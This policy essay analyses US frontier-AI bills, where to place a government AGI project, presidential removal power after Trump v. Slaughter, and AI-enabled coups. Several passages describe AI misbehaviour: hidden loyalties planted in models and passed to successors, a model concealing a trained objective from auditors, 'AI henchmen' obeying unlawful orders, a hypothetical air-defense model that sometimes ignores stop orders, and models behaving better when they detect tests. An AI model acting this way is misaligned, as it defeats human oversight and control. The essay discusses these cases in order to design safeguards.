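Members of Congress have three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

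Hashim and colleagues find that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and how much proof they require.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power to block a model | The military's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organizations | Yes, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Doubtful, judging by the July version |
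| MONITOR | Independent organizations | Yes, since release requires approval | As described so far, covers companies |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Yes, and models must meet government standards | As described so far, covers companies |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

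Relying on government testers looks sensible while there are so few companies to test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than audits by a private industry that doesn't exist yet. But government testers need money from Congress every year, and private ones might keep working through a hostile administration.

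None of the bills seems designed for a government AGI project. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A national project would easily exceed that threshold, and a company that trained the model under contract would probably be covered. But if the Pentagon trained the model itself and did not sell it, its lawyers could argue that it was not operating in commerce. Courts also often hesitate to apply general regulatory statutes to the federal government unless Congress has clearly said that they cover it.

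Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills as rules for AI companies, and mention no provision for models that the military builds or retrains. Schiff has a separate bill aimed at the Pentagon, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, from June 2026. It would set limits and oversight for weapons and surveillance systems that use AI, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Restricting some of the military's uses is different from having someone outside the Pentagon judge its models.

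Adding one sentence that extends the definition of a developer to federal agencies and their contractors could close most of the gap. It would also provoke a dispute over classified information and the president's authority as commander in chief, which may be why bill sponsors trying to win votes have focused on companies.

### When the user wants a faulty model now

Suppose that during a crisis with China, the Pentagon wants a new model to help run air defenses by the end of the week. Testers have found that in 1 trial out of 50, the model carries on after an operator tells it to stop. Commanders think they can manage the problem, but the testers want a month to fix it.

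Today, the fault would probably not keep the model out of service. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so it could miss the fault. The tests under NSPM-11 ought to catch it, because a system that ignores an order to stop is hard to call controllable. But the defense secretary is in charge of both the commanders and the NSA. If the model counted as part of an autonomous weapon, it would need the senior officials' approval, unless the deputy secretary waived the review on grounds of urgency. If a company had built the model, its outside auditor would report the fault to the board of directors under the September accord. The company could then hold the model back, but it would risk being treated as Anthropic was.

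FRONTIER would give the testers more help with a commercial model. Independent evaluators might find the fault earlier, and the regulator could block the model if it was dangerous enough. But without a binding standard, the regulator would have to defend that judgment against the Pentagon during a crisis.

Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval before release, so delay would favor the testers. Much would depend on whether supplying one military customer counted as a release. The SAFE AI Act is clearer on this point, because its evaluators would test a model before any internal or external use. The commerce secretary could then refuse approval, and the defense secretary would have to take the dispute to the president. But most of the act's rules would start 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

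If the government had built the model, all three bills might be irrelevant. Only Hastings-Woodhouse's board would clearly have authority over it, provided air defense was on its list. Two of its five members could keep the model out of service until the fault was fixed, and the Pentagon could not overrule them.

That might be the wrong result, because if the old air defense system misses far more missiles than the new model would, a month's delay could lead to more deaths than the fault would. The testers know how often the model fails to follow an order, but neither they nor a board of AI experts would know how likely an attack is. The commanders know more about a possible attack, but they have an interest in believing they can manage the fault.

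An emergency exception could deal with this. The president, rather than the Pentagon, could read the testers' objections and then approve the model in writing for one named use for 30 days. Congress's intelligence and armed services committees would immediately get a copy of the approval, which would expire unless the board agreed to extend it. The model would reach the air defense crews that week, but the Pentagon could not use the same approval to put it on other networks.

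The White House already uses a rule of this kind for vendors that agencies are supposed to drop under NSPM-11. An agency that needs to keep such a vendor can get an exception of up to a year, and the agency's head must personally report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The unclassified text has no similar rule for an agency that wants to use a model that has failed a safety test.

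## Does a defense project give the president more control than other designs?

The president would be at the top of any government AGI project. A president can dismiss the energy secretary as easily as the defense secretary, and civilian departments such as Treasury and State quickly obeyed President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's models. Supporters and opponents of a military project can agree on this, but they disagree about how much more control a president would gain if the project belonged to the Pentagon.

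### What a military home adds

Soldiers have a legal duty to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of nuclear launch authority, gives the penalties for refusing a lawful order as up to five years of confinement in peacetime and up to death in wartime. A civilian engineer who refuses an instruction may lose the job but will rarely go to prison, and can resign immediately. The difference matters most for orders that are lawful but reckless, such as an order to connect a poorly tested model to a military network.

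A civilian department mostly does what Congress has told it to do by law, but the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so a president can claim some authority over military operations that Congress did not grant and cannot easily take away. Courts can reject that claim, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 after President Truman relied on it to have his commerce secretary seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A president could make the same claim about an AGI project in any department, but judges would probably find it more convincing if the project controlled weapons.

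Congress and the public would learn less about a defense project than about other designs. The government publishes its total intelligence spending but very few details, and parts of the Pentagon's budget are classified. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only eight members, the chair and senior minority member of each of four committees. The president can limit notice of a covert operation to another group of eight, the congressional leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. A member who learned in this way that an AGI project was reckless could complain to the president but could not explain the problem to the colleagues whose votes might stop the project.

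The energy secretary has a similar waiver for secret nuclear weapons programs, so an AGI project at the Energy Department could be nearly as secret as a defense project if officials classed it as weapons work.

Placing the project in the military restrains the president in one respect. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing the law inside the United States, whereas the Department of Homeland Security does so every day. A president who wanted to use AGI to track political opponents might therefore prefer a civilian department. The Act has exceptions, and presidents test its limits. Knight-Boyle notes that in 2025 Trump sent 700 Marines and 2,000 National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids.

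The table compares four kinds of organization that could run or supervise an AGI project. It describes the usual case.

| | Defense agency | Civilian department | Independent board | Private contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints its leaders** | The president, with Senate consent | The president, with Senate consent | The president, with Senate consent | The company's own board |
| **Who can remove them** | The president | The president | Probably the president, since June 2026 | The company's own board |
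| **Who pays** | Congress, partly through classified budgets | Congress, mostly in public | Congress, mostly in public | Customers and investors, including the government |
| **What outsiders learn** | Sometimes only eight members of Congress learn of a program | Most of its work, except on nuclear weapons | Its decisions, unless they are classified | What it tells investors and the press, but little about classified contracts |
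| **Can it take the president to court?** | Almost never | Almost never | Rarely, though dismissed members can sue | Yes |

A defense agency and a civilian department differ mainly in how much they disclose and how severely they can punish refusal. The contractor is the only one of the four designs whose leaders the president neither appoints nor dismisses, although those leaders may not feel very independent if the company has only one customer.

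### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could block a dangerous model, but its members would have less reason to do so if the president could dismiss them for it. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made it much more likely that the president could. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress may not require a president to have a good reason, such as neglect of duty, for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. Trump had dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on to protect the leaders of dozens of agencies from dismissal.

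The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person. The majority concluded that anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, who can ensure this only by being free to dismiss them. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a general removal power and that the founders disagreed about it.

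The ruling probably covers an AGI board, but this is not certain because the majority did not fully define executive power. Its clearest examples were actions an agency takes toward private parties, such as making rules for them or suing them. A board that only supervised a government project would do neither, so its lawyers could argue that the ruling on the FTC doesn't apply to it. But deciding whether a federal project may take its next step looks like executive work, and if the Pentagon ran the project, the president could also invoke command of the armed forces.

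The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, kept its protection in a separate case the same day. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let a Fed governor argue her case before it fired her. The Court justified the special treatment by the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would not have.

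Congress could also create its own inspectors. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist" them on the president. Such inspectors could read the project's test results and warn Congress about them. They probably could not stop a training run, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot let an official it can remove make executive decisions.

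The best remaining option is to keep the president from getting a model approved by dismissing board members. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum, a supermajority and Senate consent for new members. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to approve a model, and the president dismisses three members who oppose it. If the law forbids training without the board's approval, the project has to wait until the Senate confirms at least two more members. If the law lets training continue unless the board objects, the same three dismissals allow it to go ahead. Requiring approval before training therefore protects the board better than promising its members that they will keep their jobs.

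A president with a friendly Senate could still fill the board with supporters, or ignore the law. Congress could add some protection by paying for the project in stages and voting again before each much larger training run. The courts have never doubted that Congress controls federal spending. But staged funding would be slow, and it would work badly if private investors paid for the computing. Congress would also need to set these limits at the start. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any later attempt to take power back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override.

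### Three ways to seize power with AI

A president who controlled an AGI project would not necessarily abuse it, and other people could abuse it too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military commanders and AI company leaders.

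One way for a president to gain control is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the president. This would be much easier if one chain of command paid for the model, trained it, tested it and used it, because nobody outside would have to agree on whose instructions the model put first. A private contractor's engineers would at least know that their customer had asked for a model that obeyed one person above the law. A civilian agency that supplied many departments would have to explain why one user outranked all the others. The danger is also greater in the armed forces than elsewhere, because the AI would be replacing people with weapons.

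A second way is to build a secret loyalty into a model, the kind of hidden bias that Hadshar and Davidson hope rival labs would catch. That model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors by helping to train them. Putting the project in the military changes less here, because the danger comes from having the same organization build and review the model, and a private lab that tests its own models has the same weakness. The president may not be the most likely person to do this, since planting a loyalty takes technical skill and access that the project's director has and the president lacks. Military security could make it harder for one disloyal engineer to interfere with training, but compartmentalization would also leave fewer colleagues who understood enough of the training to notice something odd.

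The third way is exclusive access. A few officials might have an AI that was better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, while everyone who might oppose them had something much weaker. They could use it to outmaneuver their rivals, as Kokotajlo fears, without breaking the law at first. Combining the sponsor with the first user matters most here, because the agency would have a legitimate reason to get the system early, keep it secret and plan operations with it. If a civilian builder gave every department and congressional oversight staff the same model on the same day, a small group would have much less of a head start.

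### Why the number of people matters

A seizure of power usually needs many people to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officers, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying it. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, even though each remaining officer is as likely to refuse as before.

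The numbers are invented, and real officers influence one another. One public refusal might encourage others to refuse, or a few arrests might deter them. Copies of an AI model are much more alike than people are. If a thousand copies got the same unlawful order, most would probably respond the same way, so together they might offer about as much protection as a single officer. This similarity could help or hurt, depending on how the model was trained.

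People can refuse an unlawful order only if they can tell that it is unlawful. Knight-Boyle describes this problem for nuclear missile crews, who sit in underground bunkers and would not know why a launch order had arrived. Only the senior officers at the command center and probably the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to question it. An AI agent that did one small part of a larger plan would be in the same position. It might sort a list of names without being told that someone planned to arrest the people on it.

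Officials have sometimes improvised checks on the president that the law does not provide. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's erratic behavior, told officers to confirm any nuclear launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, did something similar around the end of Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that nobody in the launch chain would have had to obey either man. She also quotes two scholars who think that depending on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and constitutionally troubling. An obedient AI would remove even this weak protection, because it would have no reason to confirm the president's orders with anyone else.

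### Steerable AI and AI that refuses

NSPM-11 relies heavily on commanders and agency heads, whom it makes responsible for protecting civil liberties. In it, the White House attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum leaves accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The final section bars lawsuits against the government for breaking the memorandum's promises.

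A White House memorandum defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It defines a steerable AI system as one whose internal behavior people can shape "to pursue a given set of objectives", without specifying whose objectives or requiring them to be lawful. Another part of the memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, so the definition is not permission to break it. But an agency could build a system that fully met the definition and would carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one, in which case the law would restrain only the person giving the order.

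Steerability is still worth having. A commander needs it to redirect an AI system that is about to hit the wrong target, and engineers would need it to train a system to respect the law. The White House also asks agencies to fund research on steerability that serves "mission requirements, including constitutional protections".

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the law to go further. They argue that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and should refuse to break it even on that person's orders. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It may usually obey the law, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit to avoid attention, but it will break the law whenever that helps its boss and it expects to get away with it.

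*Law-Following AI* argues that the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government. Legal immunity often prevents courts from making officials or the state pay for illegal acts, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a government henchman. The paper therefore proposes that an agency should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in high-stakes work. The agent would concentrate on basic criminal law, constitutional law and the law on injuries to others. It would not have to obey every minor regulation, and it could take some legal risk when the law was unclear.

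The proposal draws partly on an old principle that employees and other agents have their own duty to obey the law, whatever their employer wants. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that the ordinary law on agents assumes this duty. An employer could get around it by replacing employees with AI henchmen.

Laws written for people do not always fit AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine, and that an act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when an AI system does it a billion times. If an AI system read millions of public posts to identify a president's critics, each step might be legal.

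A bigger difficulty is who interprets the law. Justice Department lawyers give the executive branch its official view of what is legal. If the AI had to accept their opinions, a president could get around its refusals by obtaining a favorable opinion first. If it used its own judgment, software would be overruling elected officials on disputed legal questions, and the Pentagon made a similar objection when a company set the limits. One compromise is to use the rule for soldiers, who are supposed to presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI system could follow the same rule and send doubtful cases to a judge or to a lawyer outside the chain of command. This would catch some of the worst abuses, though it would miss clever ones.

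If the Pentagon had the weights, it could also retrain a law-following model to obey illegal orders, perhaps in a few days. If a company built the model to refuse such orders, the Pentagon might treat the refusals as a way to "prevent use of" a system it depends on, which NSPM-11 tells agencies not to tolerate from vendors. The proposal therefore needs Congress to require the refusals, and someone outside the project to check that the model in use is the one that passed testing.

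### How the president got sole authority over nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the defense secretary has no veto. This arrangement began as a way to restrain the armed forces. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history published by The President and the Bomb, a website about nuclear command, says that Truman played only a small part in the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On August 10, 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, he ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

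The rule stayed informal for three years. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked who could authorize an atomic attack, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might do it on their own initiative. That September, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30, left the decision to the president, to be made "when he considers such decision to be required". The council declined to decide in advance when the country would use the bomb, because nobody could predict the circumstances.

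No law gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The White House wrongly announced in 1950 that only the president could authorize an atomic attack "by law". The constitutional arguments for this authority came later, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the policy as recently as 2024. Knight-Boyle quotes President Kennedy as saying in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that "history had given him this power". For a time, a secret 1943 agreement had even required the United States to get British consent before using the bomb against another country.

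Civilian custody of atomic bombs strengthened the president's control because the armed forces could not use the ones the Atomic Energy Commission still held. A civilian builder of AGI could likewise keep generals from using a model without permission while leaving the president free to use it. A project that also needs to restrain the president must require someone else's consent before the model is used.

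The precedent also suggests that emergency arrangements last. Truman adopted his rule at the end of a world war, when very few bombs existed, and it has survived for more than 80 years. But a nuclear arsenal gives a president little power at home, because it can't be used to win a court case or intimidate a journalist. A president could use AGI against domestic opponents every day without most people noticing, so sole authority over AGI would be far more dangerous to democracy.

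### The armed forces could already seize power

Defenders of a military project have a good reply in Aschenbrenner's point that the US armed forces could already seize power and never have. Officers swear an oath to the Constitution, study the law of war and serve under civilians. An AI company's employees do none of this, and its founder may control most of the shareholder votes. If a few people must have AGI first, there is a reasonable case for choosing people with that training.

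But that record comes from armed forces made up of people, and much depends on how quickly machines replace them and where. A military that used AGI to design better radar would keep nearly all its protection against a coup, but it could lose most of that protection within a few years if it handed command of its drones, communications and internal security to one model, even if every remaining officer was loyal to the Constitution. A coup also does not require control of every unit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that some have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

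### Safeguards and how to test them

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI projects make and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, check the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon already follows part of the last recommendation, since it has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. A single national project would probably end this reliance on several suppliers unless the government kept other AI developers in business.

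In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors can find a hidden aim. They trained a model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The planted objective was much less dangerous than loyalty to a would-be dictator, and a determined plotter would hide an objective better. Still, the result suggests that outside reviewers need the weights and the training data, which a secret defense project would be especially reluctant to share. The project could repeat the exercise with each new model and publish how often its auditors succeeded.

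It is easier to check whether access is really shared. Congress could ask how many people outside the first user's chain of command can use the best model, how long they waited for it, and whether their version is as capable. If the defense secretary's staff had a model six months before the inspectors assigned to watch them, shared access would not be working as a safeguard.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division that would plan for internal power grabs. The division would need a way to reach Congress and the courts without going through the project's leaders, since they might be the ones attempting a power grab.

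An outside inspector could also test the refusals directly by sending the model a plainly unlawful order through its normal channels, without telling the operators. The inspector would record whether the model refused and whether anyone outside the chain of command learned of the order, then check how many people would have to approve retraining the model to obey. If only one person's approval was needed, the refusals would offer little protection. Congress would learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, since models may behave better when they detect a test.
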